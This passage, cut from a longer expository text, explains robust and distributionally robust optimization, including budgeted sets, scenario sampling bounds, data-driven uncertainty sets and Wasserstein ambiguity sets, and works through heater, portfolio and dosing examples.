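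Shared errors remove this advantage. If all the heaters have the same error, uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, keeping the true risk to 5 percent requires a total output of 84.7, however many heaters there are. Using the budget for independent errors would understate the output needed.

The price of robustness also depends on the alternatives. In the earlier variant, the operator controls each heater separately and has measured ten of them exactly. If those ten can supply the whole output of 100, protection does not reduce it, because another nominal optimum avoids the uncertain heaters. But if no heater can run above 4, the measured ones supply only 40, which leaves 60 kW for the other fifteen to draw. Full protection limits their output to 60/1.2 = 50, so the total falls to 90, even though the errors are the same in both cases.

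Choosing Γ for a real problem is a separate question. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) described principled ways to fit budgeted sets to data as still largely unknown.

### Robust optima that waste performance

Robust optimization sometimes gives up performance without adding protection. Suppose an investor divides 100 units of money between two funds. Fund A returns exactly 1 for each unit, and fund B returns p, where p can be anywhere from 1 to 3. In the worst case p is 1, so every division returns 100 and is a robust optimum. Software that optimizes only the worst case might put everything into A, even though B never returns less than A and returns more whenever p is above 1.

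Iancu and Trichakis (2014) proposed a remedy in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, based on the economist Vilfredo Pareto's idea of efficiency. One robust optimum dominates another if it does at least as well for every u in U and strictly better for some. A robust optimum is Pareto robustly optimal if no other dominates it. In the example, the only such solution is to put everything into B.

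For linear problems, finding such a decision takes one extra step after the robust problem is solved. The software picks a point û in the interior of U, such as the nominal values, and optimizes the objective at û while requiring the decision to keep the best worst-case value. If û is p = 2, fund A returns 100 and fund B returns 200, so this step selects B.

To see why the method works in general, suppose another decision y dominated its answer x. Then y would do at least as well as x throughout U and strictly better at some u′ in U. Because û is in the interior of U, it is a weighted average of u′ and another point of U, with positive weight on u′. The objective is linear in u, so y's advantage at û is the same weighted average of its advantages at those two points, which is positive. This contradicts the choice of x as the best decision at û. A point on the edge of U might not work, since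 the two funds tie at p = 1, for instance.

The extra problem is about as hard to solve as the robust problem. Iancu and Trichakis report significant potential gains in portfolio, inventory and project management problems. The comparison can also include constraint slack, so that among robust optima with equal objective values, the software selects one that stays further from the edge in ordinary cases.

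Their remedy can miss improvements when some decisions can wait. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from radiotherapy. Two parts of a tumor each need a total dose between 50 and 60, and doctors learn the exact requirements halfway through treatment. Each half of the treatment delivers a dose between 20 and 40 to both parts, and healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the total. In the worst case the total has to be 60.

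If the doctors fix both doses in advance, every plan that adds up to 60 does equally well in all cases, so any first dose from 20 to 40 appears Pareto robustly optimal. The first dose matters when they can adapt the second. Suppose both parts turn out to need only 50. After a first dose of 25, the doctors can give another 25 and stop at 50. After a first dose of 35, they must still give at least 20, for a total of 55, or 60 if they keep to the original second dose of 25. First doses of up to 30 leave every useful second dose available and still guarantee enough radiation in the worst case.

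### Fixing the loss and maximizing the protection

A decision maker may know how much loss is acceptable but have little idea how large the uncertainty set should be. Berthold, Heller and Seidel (2022), in *The Concept of Inverse Robustness*, therefore fix the loss and look for the largest set that a decision can cover. Let f(x, u) be the cost to minimize, g(x, u) ≤ 0 the constraint, ū the nominal data, f* the nominal optimal cost and ε the acceptable loss. They choose a decision x and a set W within U to

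maximize V(W)

subject to f(x, u) ≤ f* + ε and g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in W, with ū in W.

V measures the size of W, for example by its volume or probability. Unlike an ordinary robust problem, this one is always feasible if the nominal problem has an optimal solution and W is allowed to contain only ū.

For the heaters, f is minus the total output. If W must be a budgeted set, the problem is to find the largest Γ for a given loss. A loss of 10 gives x = 3.6 and Γ = 13.9, with an exponential bound of 2.1 percent on the risk. A loss of 2 gives Γ = 2.55 and a bound of 88 percent, which is almost no guarantee. At that loss, the actual risk is 34.5 percent if each coefficient is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The most protection available for a given loss may therefore be too little.

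Maximizing the set tends to leave out extreme cases. Berthold and colleagues consider the problem of minimizing x subject to x ≥ u¹⁰⁰, where u lies between 0 and 1 and its nominal value is 0. Covering the whole range raises the objective from 0 to 1, but raising it to only 0.1 covers every u up to 0.977. This looks like a very good tradeoff if all values of u are equally likely, but if u is usually above 0.98, the decision will usually violate the constraint. Using probability for V would correct this, but it requires knowing the distribution, which the uncertainty set was supposed to make unnecessary.

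In another of their examples, x ≥ 0 must satisfy x(u − 1) + exp(u) − 1 ≤ 0, where u has a standard normal distribution. For any u below 1, a large enough x satisfies the constraint, but no x does if u is 1 or more. The probability of satisfying the constraint therefore cannot exceed about 84 percent, however much loss the decision maker accepts.

*Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (2016) also turns the problem around, looking for the largest uncertainty set under which a given solution remains optimal. The radius of robust feasibility, which Berthold and colleagues treat as a special case of their method, is the largest size of the set at which some decision still satisfies the constraints. If the heaters must deliver a total output of at least 90, this radius is an error of 11.1 percent in every coefficient.

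## Building uncertainty sets from data, 2006 to 2026

The heater operator knew that no error could exceed 0.2. More often, people have only records of past cases and must work out from them how large an uncertainty set to use. That depends on how often they can accept a violation, so most methods for fitting sets to data start from a chance constraint,

Pr[f(x, u) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − ε,

which lets the decision x violate the constraint with probability at most ε.

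### Enforcing a chance constraint with a robust one

In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore trace chance constraints to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959 and give two reasons why these constraints are hard to handle directly. Checking one decision means computing an integral with as many dimensions as there are uncertain numbers. The decisions that satisfy the constraint may also form a nonconvex set. For example, suppose x must lie within 1 of u, and u is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If the constraint must hold with probability at least one half, x can be from −1 to 1 or from 9 to 11, but not in between.

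A robust constraint avoids both difficulties. If U contains the true u with probability 95 percent, any decision that satisfies the constraint for every u in U also satisfies it for the true u with probability at least 95 percent.

Such a set is sufficient but often much larger than necessary. Suppose the twenty-five heaters have independent errors, each uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. A box that contains all twenty-five coefficients with probability 95 percent must let each error reach 99.8 percent of its limit, since 0.998²⁵ is about 0.95. The total output is then 83.4, barely above the 83.3 under full protection. The heaters could run at a total output of 96.3 and still overrun only 5 percent of the time. The box is so restrictive because most of the combinations it guards against would not cause an overrun.

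Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, give a more exact condition. Let u be the uncertain numbers, such as the outputs of the heaters, and let v be the weights that a decision places on them. A closed, bounded and convex set U enforces the chance constraint if, for every v, the largest value of v′u over U is at least the 1 − ε quantile of v′u. If U does not meet this condition for some v, the guarantee fails for some linear constraint.

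When all the heaters run at the same output, a box 19 percent as wide as the full one gives the right reserve, although it contains the true coefficients only about once in 10¹⁸ cases. The same box is far too small for a plan that uses a single heater, which would exceed its reserve about 40 percent of the time. A good set, like the ellipsoid, can leave out the true coefficients, but it has to provide enough reserve for every plan the optimizer might choose.

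### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, did without an explicit set. Their scenario approach draws N independent cases u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᴺ⁾ from the distribution of u and enforces the constraint in all of them:

minimize c′x subject to f(x, u⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is an ordinary problem with N constraints. The solution satisfies the sampled cases by construction, so what matters is how often it will violate new ones. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the main result. If f is convex in x and

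N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of decision variables, then with probability at least 1 − β the solution violates the constraint in a new case with probability at most ε.

The violation probability ε applies to the next case, while β is the risk that the N sampled cases were unrepresentative. Because β appears inside a logarithm, making it tiny requires relatively few extra samples.

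Suppose a manufacturer has measured many sets of twenty-five heaters and wants to fix a separate output for each position in the set, so d = 25. With ε = 0.05 and β equal to one in a million, the formula gives 40 × (13.8 + 25), or 1,553 sets. The formula doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know it or to assume that errors within a set are independent.

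### Why a few cases determine the solution

In a linear problem with two variables, the optimum is usually a corner where two constraint lines cross. Removing any other line leaves that corner optimal. Similarly, in a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled constraints, called support constraints, affect the solution. They are all active, so the scenario solution lies on the edge of the hardest cases in the sample.

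The other cases then act as a test. Pick any 25 of the N cases and solve the problem with those alone. If the resulting plan has a violation probability above 5 percent, each of the remaining N − 25 cases has less than a 95 percent chance of satisfying it, and the plan had no influence on which cases came up. The chance that it passes them all is below 0.95ᴺ⁻²⁵. The final solution comes from some group of 25, and there are C(N, 25) groups, the number of ways to choose 25 cases from N. The probability of ending up with a bad plan is therefore at most

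C(N, 25) × 0.95ᴺ⁻²⁵.

The first factor grows like a power of N while the second shrinks exponentially, so the product falls below one in a million at about 3,080 cases.

This count is wasteful because it treats every group as a separate chance of failure. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), found the exact probability for problems that always have d support constraints, and the same expression is an upper bound for other convex problems. It requires

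Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The left-hand side is the probability of fewer than d successes in N trials that each succeed with probability ε. For the heaters, 1,110 sets are enough. The formula that gives 1,553 is a simpler, slightly looser version of this condition. An early formula of Campi and Calafiore would have required 4,292 sets.

If all the heaters must run at one common output, d is 1 and 270 sets are enough. The solution depends only on the set with the largest total draw. A 271st set is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so on average it exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/271, or 0.4 percent. To be almost certain that the risk is below 5 percent, the manufacturer has to accept a plan whose risk is usually far lower. If the errors are independent and uniform, the plan's total output is typically about 94, compared with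 the 96.3 that an exact calculation would allow.

Convexity is essential to this argument. Suppose each case forbids a short interval of values and the goal is to find the smallest permitted x above zero. If the forbidden intervals overlap in a chain that starts at zero, removing any one of them opens a gap and changes the answer. The solution then depends on all N cases, although there is only one variable, and no cases are left to test it. The theory also assumes that the sampled problem is feasible for every possible sample and has a unique solution (*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, 2013).

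Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the approach to nonconvex problems by first finding the solution and then counting the cases that support it. In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) offer free software that does this for convex problems. For a solution found from 1,553 cases, their formula bounds the violation probability at 4.1 percent if the solution has all 25 possible support cases, and at 1.9 percent if it has only five. The software can also let the solution violate some sampled cases in return for a penalty, and each violated case counts as a support case.

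Campi and colleagues applied the approach to a controller that suppresses noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. With ε = 1 percent, β = 10⁻¹⁰ and three variables, they needed 5,206 sampled systems. Their controller keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 in at least 99 percent of systems. The nominal controller removes the noise completely if the parameter estimates are exact, but in some other systems the output variance exceeds 1.16. A computer sampled the systems uniformly from a range that the designers had chosen, so the 99 percent figure applies to that range and is weak evidence about real systems unless they vary in a similar way.

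Extra data make a scenario solution more cautious. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that when a constraint is linear in u, enforcing it in every sampled case is the same as using the smallest convex set that contains the sample as the uncertainty set. That set grows with N until it covers everything that can happen. With 10,000 sets of heaters, the total output at a common setting would typically fall to about 92, and more data would keep lowering it slowly toward 83.3. A planner can avoid this by using no more cases than the bound requires, or by discarding some of the worst cases and correcting the bound accordingly.

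### From a hypothesis test to an uncertainty set

Bertsimas and colleagues wanted uncertainty sets that shrink as data accumulate. Their method starts with a hypothesis test, which rejects a proposed distribution if the data would be too surprising under it. The distributions that the test doesn't reject form a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the test's error rate. This region is an ambiguity set with the test's threshold as its radius. For each v, the method then finds an upper bound on the 1 − ε quantile of v′u that holds for every distribution in the region. If the bound has a suitable convex form, there is exactly one closed convex set U over which the maximum of v′u equals the bound for every v. With probability at least 1 − α, every decision that is robust over U satisfies the chance constraint.

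A small example uses Pearson's chi-square test. Suppose the twenty-five heaters at each site come from a single factory batch. Every coefficient is 1.0 in an ordinary batch and 1.2 in a faulty one. Of 1,000 past batches, 10 were faulty. Both α and ε are 5 percent.

For a proposed fault rate p, the test computes

1,000 × [(p − 0.01)²/p + (p − 0.01)²/(1 − p)]

and rejects p if the result exceeds 3.84. The rates that survive run from 0.54 to 1.83 percent, and they make up the confidence region.

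To bound the 95 percent quantile, Bertsimas and colleagues use the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. It can't be lower than the quantile, because every outcome in the worst 5 percent is at least as large as the quantile. At the highest surviving fault rate, faulty batches make up 1.83 of the worst 5 percentage points, or 36.6 percent of them. The average coefficient in that group is 1 + 0.366 × 0.2 = 1.073, so the uncertainty set is

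U = {a : 1.0 ≤ a ≤ 1.073}.

The robust constraint 25 × 1.073x ≤ 100 gives a total output of 93.2. Enforcing the constraint for all 1,000 recorded batches, including the faulty ones, would give 83.3. With more records and the same 1 percent fault rate, the upper end of U would fall toward 1.04 and the output would rise toward 96.2.

In the example, an output of 100 already satisfies the chance constraint because faults are rarer than 5 percent. Reducing the output to 93.2 lowers the draw in a faulty batch from 120 kW to 112 kW, but this still exceeds the limit, so overruns are just as frequent. The reduction in output comes from using the average of the tail instead of the quantile, and more data don't remove it.

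The choice of test depends on what is known about the errors. If they are known to be independent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can put a band around the observed distribution of each one, and the resulting set makes use of the tendency of independent errors to cancel. If the records of different coefficients come from different times, they don't show how the coefficients vary together, and the method produces a box. With 25 coefficients and α and ε at 5 percent, each coefficient needs 3,451 records before the box becomes narrower than the limits known in advance.

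The threshold of the test also matters. For a set based on the mean and covariance, Bertsimas and colleagues compared a general formula with the bootstrap, which estimates a threshold by repeatedly resampling the data. With 500 data points in two dimensions, the bootstrap reduced the permitted error in the mean from 1.706 to 0.105. Its guarantee is only approximate for a finite sample, so part of this reduction comes from giving up strict validity.

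### How the fitted sets performed

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their sets on a simulated market of ten independent assets. All had an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent, but some had a small chance of a very large loss. They used 500 past returns, set α and ε to 10 percent, and aimed to maximize the return that a portfolio exceeds 90 percent of the time.

A traditional box built from the known limits put all the money into the first asset, which has the smallest possible loss. The box fitted to the data gave the same portfolio, with a 10 percent worst-case return of −1.095 percent. The set based on means and covariances spread the money almost evenly and averaged −0.397 percent over 100 repetitions. A set that also captured skewness averaged −0.411 percent, and a version of the scenario approach that discards some cases averaged −0.539 percent.

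Shrinking an uncertainty set did not always improve the solution. When Bertsimas and colleagues removed the impossible returns from the mean-and-covariance set, the optimizer moved everything into the first asset. The guaranteed return rose slightly, from −1.125 to −1.095 percent, but the portfolio's actual return became much worse. The guarantee was a poor guide to performance under the original set, where the portfolio actually returned about −0.4 percent.

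Their other experiment estimated the median waiting time of the tenth customer in a queue. With 10,000 observations, Kingman's bound, a standard formula, gave an average upper limit of 55.1, while a data-driven set gave 34.6. Dividing the permitted risk among the constraints more cleverly lowered this to 25.8, and a further refinement lowered it to 14.4.

Bertsimas and colleagues warn that if a modeller tries several sets and keeps the one with the best objective value, the chosen set may fail much more often than α suggests, because this choice favours sets that happen to be too small for the data. They recommend building the sets on half the data and comparing the solutions on the other half. Conformal methods, such as the one in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026), also hold back data to restore coverage after fitting a set's shape.

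### Fitting a budgeted set to recorded cases

Planners have usually chosen the ranges and the budget Γ of a budgeted set by judgment. In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng proposed a way to fit them to data. They start from N recorded cost vectors, such as the travel times on every road on N different days, and want the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over those records. They replace the records with a budgeted set and bound the resulting loss, because problems such as choosing a route are much easier to solve with a budgeted set than with a list of cases.

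The bound uses two factors, A and B. Every cost vector in the budgeted set must be at most A times some weighted average of the records, item by item. Every record must be at most B times some vector in the budgeted set. Let y be the best decision for the budgeted set and x* the best one for the records. Because decisions can't be negative,

- y's worst cost over the records is at most B times its worst cost over the budgeted set,
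- that cost is no higher than the worst cost of x* over the budgeted set,
- and the worst cost of x* over the budgeted set is at most A times its worst cost over the records.

The decision y therefore costs at most AB times the optimum. The same set and factor apply to any problem with nonnegative decisions and those uncertain costs.

The simplest construction, the outer heuristic, gives each cost its observed range and chooses the smallest Γ for which the set contains every record. Suppose there are three items and two records, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each cost then ranges from 0 to 1 and Γ is 2, so the set allows the first and third items to both cost 1, which happens in neither record. The factor AB is 2. It falls to 1.5 if the costs instead start at (0.5, 0.5, 0), each can rise by 1, and Γ is 1.

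Finding the best set is hard because even computing A for a given set is NP-hard. Fairbrother and colleagues could use an exact method only on small problems. With three items and up to 40 records, it reached its two-hour limit more often as the number of records grew. The outer heuristic took at most 21 seconds with 100 items and 100 records. In theory its factor could be as large as N, but in 500 random tests with 50 records each, its decisions were close to optimal. A more elaborate search improved the factor by less than 0.5 percent and took about 400 seconds per problem.

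They also planned routes through a Chicago street network with 1,318 road segments, using up to 1,000 recorded cases. The outer heuristic again had the best guarantee, and its routes performed about as well as those from a second heuristic that builds the set outward from the average.

The factor AB compares the decision with the best one for the recorded days. It does not measure how likely tomorrow's traffic is to fall within the set, so a planner who needs that probability has to test the chosen route on new data.

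### What the guarantees assume about sampling

The scenario and hypothesis-test guarantees both require the records to be independent draws from the distribution that will produce future cases. A large number of records doesn't ensure this. Suppose the 1,553 records are readings from only 100 days, and readings from the same day are nearly identical. The sample then contains about 100 independent cases. With 25 variables and β at one in a million, the scenario formula guarantees only that the violation probability is below 78 percent.

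A weaker guarantee still holds if conditions change by a limited amount. Campi and Calafiore consider two distributions where no event is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the second as under the first. If that number is 2, a plan with a 5 percent violation probability under the first has at most a 10 percent violation probability under the second. No such number exists if something that was impossible when the records were made later becomes possible, such as a new type of heater fault.

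*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies the problem that a decision can also change the distribution. For example, if heaters draw more power as they wear out, and a new plan runs them harder, records from gentler use will understate how much power they draw under that plan.

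## Protecting against a set of probability distributions, 2010 to 2026

The hypothesis-test method of Bertsimas and colleagues first collects the distributions that fit the data and then converts them into an uncertainty set. Distributionally robust optimization uses the collection directly, as what is called an ambiguity set, so the choice of set determines both how well the solution is protected and how much performance it gives up.

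### Sets defined by a mean and a variance

Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* is the forerunner of these methods. In it, a seller orders stock knowing only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the demand D. Scarf looked for the order quantity with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

If the seller orders q units, sales are the smaller of q and D, which equals (q + D − |D − q|)/2. The average of |D − q| is at most the square root of the average of (D − q)², so expected sales are at least

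½[q + μ − √(σ² + (q − μ)²)].

Expected sales fall to this bound when demand has just two possible values, equally far below and above q. (The lower value must not be negative.)

Suppose a unit costs 6 and sells for 10, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Scarf's rule gives an order of 94 units. In the worst case for that order, demand is 63 with probability 0.4 and 124 with probability 0.6, and the expected profit is 253. If demand were known to be normal, the best order would be 92, so Scarf's rule is not always more cautious. But if the standard deviation exceeds 82, the rule gives an order of zero, because every positive order loses money on average under some distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

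Scarf's seller knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allowed for errors in these figures as well as in the shape of the distribution. For one uncertain number ξ with estimated mean μ̂ and estimated standard deviation σ̂, their ambiguity set contains the distributions that satisfy

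|E[ξ] − μ̂| ≤ √γ₁ σ̂ and E[(ξ − μ̂)²] ≤ γ₂σ̂².

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ control the size of the set. When there are several uncertain numbers, every weighted sum of them must satisfy both conditions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) traces the field's name to Delage and Ye.

### The margin for a chance constraint

Kuhn and colleagues credit El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) and Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006) with applying such sets of distributions to requirements on a probability. For example, the probability that a load L exceeds a limit b might have to be at most ε under every distribution of L with mean m and standard deviation s.

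Let Y = L − m. For any k > 0 and t ≥ 0, if Y exceeds ks, then (Y + t)² exceeds (ks + t)². The mean of (Y + t)² is s² + t², so Markov's inequality gives

Pr(Y > ks) ≤ (s² + t²)/(ks + t)².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = s/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives k = √((1 − ε)/ε), so the chance constraint holds whenever

m + √((1 − ε)/ε) s ≤ b.

No smaller multiplier works for every distribution. A load that equals m + ks with probability 1/(1 + k²) and m − s/k otherwise has mean m and standard deviation s. If k is below √((1 − ε)/ε), the load takes the higher value with probability above ε.

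At a permitted risk of ε = 5 percent, the multiplier is 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. The gap widens as ε falls. At 0.1 percent, the multiplier is 31.6, compared with 3.09 for a normal distribution.

Suppose the heaters' errors are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a common output x, the total draw has mean 25x and standard deviation 0.1x√25 = 0.5x. The constraint 25x + 4.36 × 0.5x ≤ 100 allows a total output of at most 92.0. If the operator knew that the total draw was normally distributed, the limit would be 96.8. With a Delage and Ye set that has γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.2, the multiplier rises from 4.36 to 4.85 and the limit falls to 91.1.

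The output of 92.0 doesn't require the errors to be independent. Uncorrelated errors can still be dependent, and in the worst case the heaters' average coefficient rises by 0.087 with a probability of 5 percent. The earlier exponential bounds don't cover this possibility.

Knowing the mean and variance can be less useful than knowing the range. If all the heaters share one error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total draw has a standard deviation of 2.5x and the formula gives an output of only 69.6, although 83.3 is safe for every error up to 0.2. The formula gives a lower output because it protects against a shared error of 0.44, which is impossible if no error exceeds 0.2. Restricting the ambiguity set to errors of at most 0.2 raises the output to 83.3.

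### Sets defined by distance from the data

Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set contains some that plentiful data would rule out. The alternative is to start from the distribution P̂, which gives each of the N recorded data points a probability of 1/N, and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius. The result depends on how one measures distance.

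Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares probabilities. If value i has probability p̂ᵢ in the data and qᵢ under another distribution Q, the relative entropy is

D(P̂‖Q) = Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ/qᵢ).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when Q gives zero probability to a recorded value. A relative-entropy ball contains every Q for which the relative entropy is at most the radius.

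The Wasserstein distance between P̂ and Q is the smallest total movement of probability that turns P̂ into Q, where moving an amount of probability counts as that amount times the distance moved. For discrete distributions, a transport plan specifies the amount πᵢⱼ moved from value ξᵢ to value ξⱼ, and the Wasserstein distance is the minimum of Σ πᵢⱼ|ξᵢ − ξⱼ| over all plans that turn P̂ into Q.

Suppose a building drew 50 kW on 90 recorded days and 60 kW on the other 10, so the mean was 51 kW and the standard deviation was 3 kW. The table compares three ambiguity sets: the distributions with exactly that mean and standard deviation, a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.04, and a Wasserstein ball of radius 1.2 kW.

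| Possible distribution | Moment set | Relative-entropy ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 kW or 54 kW, equally likely | Included | Excluded (infinite) | Excluded (3.2) |
| 50 kW (80%), 60 kW (20%) | Excluded | Included (0.037) | Included (1.0) |
| 51 kW (90%), 61 kW (10%) | Excluded | Excluded (infinite) | Included (1.0) |
| 50 kW (88%), 60 kW (10%), 150 kW (2%) | Excluded | Included (0.020) | Excluded (2.0) |

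The third distribution could arise from a meter that reads 1 kW too low. It is infinitely far from the data in relative entropy because the values 50 and 60 no longer occur. In the fourth, 2 percent of the probability moves to 150 kW. Moving it to 51 kW instead would leave the relative entropy unchanged but reduce the Wasserstein distance from 2.0 to 0.02. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits small errors in the recorded values, and a relative-entropy ball suits errors in how often known events occur.

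In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) raise a more basic objection to relative entropy. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives zero probability to each exact value in the sample, so no relative-entropy ball around the sample can contain it, whereas a large enough Wasserstein ball can. The objection doesn't apply when there are finitely many possible values and all are known in advance. In that setting, relative entropy has an optimality property, explained in the next section.

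A Wasserstein ball can still have the wrong shape for a problem. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, estimate a distribution on a curve from 40 observations of a related curve. The squared distance from their estimate to the true distribution is 0.03396. A misleading distribution that leaves out nearly a third of the curve is slightly closer, at 0.03329. Any Wasserstein ball centered on the estimate and large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the misleading one.

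### Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the search for the worst one to a problem with a price λ on moving probability. Let ℓ(ξ) be the loss when the uncertain numbers equal ξ, let ξ₁, …, ξ_N be the records, and let ρ be the radius. The highest expected loss over the ball equals

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖].

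To see why this is an upper bound, consider any distribution in the ball and a transport plan that moves probability an average distance of at most ρ. The distribution's expected loss equals the expected value of (loss − λ × distance moved) plus λ times the average distance. The second term is at most λρ. The first is largest when all the probability starting at each ξᵢ moves to the ξ that maximizes the bracket. The bound therefore holds for every λ, and under conditions on the loss described below, the best λ makes it exact.

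In the building example, let the loss be the number of kilowatts above 100, and suppose the load can never exceed 150. With ρ = 1.2, the best value of λ is 5/9. Moving probability from 60 to 150 then adds 50 kW of overload and incurs a penalty of 90 × 5/9 = 50, which cancels the gain. Moving it from 50 to 150 incurs a penalty larger than the overload it adds. Every bracket therefore has a maximum of zero, and the worst expected overload is 5/9 × 1.2, or 0.67 kW. A distribution that moves 1.33 percent of the probability from 60 to 150 produces this overload.

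At a radius of zero, λρ is zero however large λ is, so λ can be large enough to stop all movement. The formula then gives the average loss in the sample, which is zero here. At a radius of 99, the average distance from the recorded loads to 150, all the probability can move to 150. The worst expected overload is then 50 kW, the same as the worst case over all possible loads, so a larger radius changes nothing. Between these limits, a decision maker who trusts the sample more can choose a smaller radius.

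The formula also shows why a Wasserstein ball penalizes decisions that are sensitive to the data. Suppose the loss changes by at most K when ξ moves by one unit. If λ = K, moving away from a record never pays, and the formula gives

worst expected loss ≤ average loss in the sample + Kρ.

This bound is exact when the loss is linear in ξ and ξ can take any value. For the loss x′ξ, the constant K measures the size of the decision x. If distance means ordinary length, K is the ordinary length of x, as in the ellipsoid's safeguard. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, K is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, as in the box's safeguard. Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026) explain this link to ordinary robust optimization in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*. The expected value of a linear loss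 depends only on the mean of ξ, and the means of all the distributions in the ball form a ball around the sample mean.

The method can fail when the loss rises faster than linearly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider a single record at 0 and the loss ξ². Moving a probability of ρ/r to the value r uses the whole radius ρ and gives an expected loss of ρr, which grows without limit as r increases. The worst expected loss is therefore infinite for any positive radius unless ξ is bounded.

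The problem remains tractable for many other losses. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that if ξ ranges over a closed convex set and the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, the worst expected loss is the optimal value of a finite convex program. The program is linear if the loss is piecewise linear, the range of ξ has linear boundaries, and distance is measured by the sum of absolute changes or by the largest absolute change. Earlier methods relied on global optimization, which was slow and could miss the worst distribution. When the concavity condition fails, the convex program still gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss, so a decision based on it may be more cautious than necessary.

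### Wasserstein balls and hard limits

The same approach gives the highest probability of breaking a limit. To break it as often as possible within a Wasserstein ball, one starts with the safe record closest to a violation and moves it just over the limit, then takes the next closest, and so on until the budget ρ runs out. For the probability of a violation to stay at or below ε, this budget must not be enough to move more than a share ε of the records. Counting the distance as zero for records already in violation, the condition is

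average distance to a violation among the closest share ε of records ≥ ρ/ε.

Because the radius is divided by ε, even a small radius can require a large safety margin. Suppose every recorded heater coefficient is exactly 1, and the distance between two lists of coefficients is the largest difference between them. With ε = 5 percent and a radius of 0.001, the plan must withstand a rise of 0.02 in every coefficient, which gives a total output of 98.0. A radius of 0.01 allows an average change of only 0.01, but that change can all fall on 5 percent of cases, so the plan must withstand a rise of 0.2 and the output falls to 83.3, the same as under full protection.

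Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz (2026), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, tested how well such constraints hold on new data. The decision x is a list of ten shares that add up to 1, and its loss is x′Qx, where Q is a matrix of uncertain numbers. The goal is to choose the shares that give the lowest threshold t for which the loss is at most t with probability at least 90 percent. They computed solutions from a sample of only 20 random matrices. Because they knew the distribution that generated the matrices, they could test each solution on 100,000 new ones. They repeated the experiment with 20 different samples.

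| Radius | Average probability of staying within t | Share of samples reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 89.8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 97.8% | 100% |

With very small radii, the solutions stayed within their thresholds only about 70 percent of the time, although they had done so in at least 95 percent of the sampled cases. At a radius of 0.2, the average was almost on target, but more than half of the samples gave a solution that missed it. The 100 percent in the last row means 20 successes in 20 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

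Bomze and colleagues conclude that the radius should be as large as possible for good performance on new data. But a larger radius also raises the threshold, which makes the guarantee less useful. If the distribution were known, the lowest threshold would be about 8.0. For the one sample they describe in detail, their results at smaller radii imply a threshold between 8.8 and 10.1 at a radius of 0.3. Once the radius is large enough, each further increase of 0.1 adds 1 to the threshold and leaves the shares unchanged, because in this problem the safety margin is the same for every choice of shares.

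Robustness worsens the nominal result more in their share portfolio, which contains the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 index, with covariances estimated from prices between 2015 and 2022. The nominal portfolio has 77 percent of its money in Berkshire Hathaway, while the robust one has no more than 29 percent in any one share. The robust portfolio raises the nominal variance by 51 percent, but it reduced the probability of exceeding the threshold from 42.9 percent to 4.6 percent on 10,000 test matrices based on prices from 2023 and 2024.

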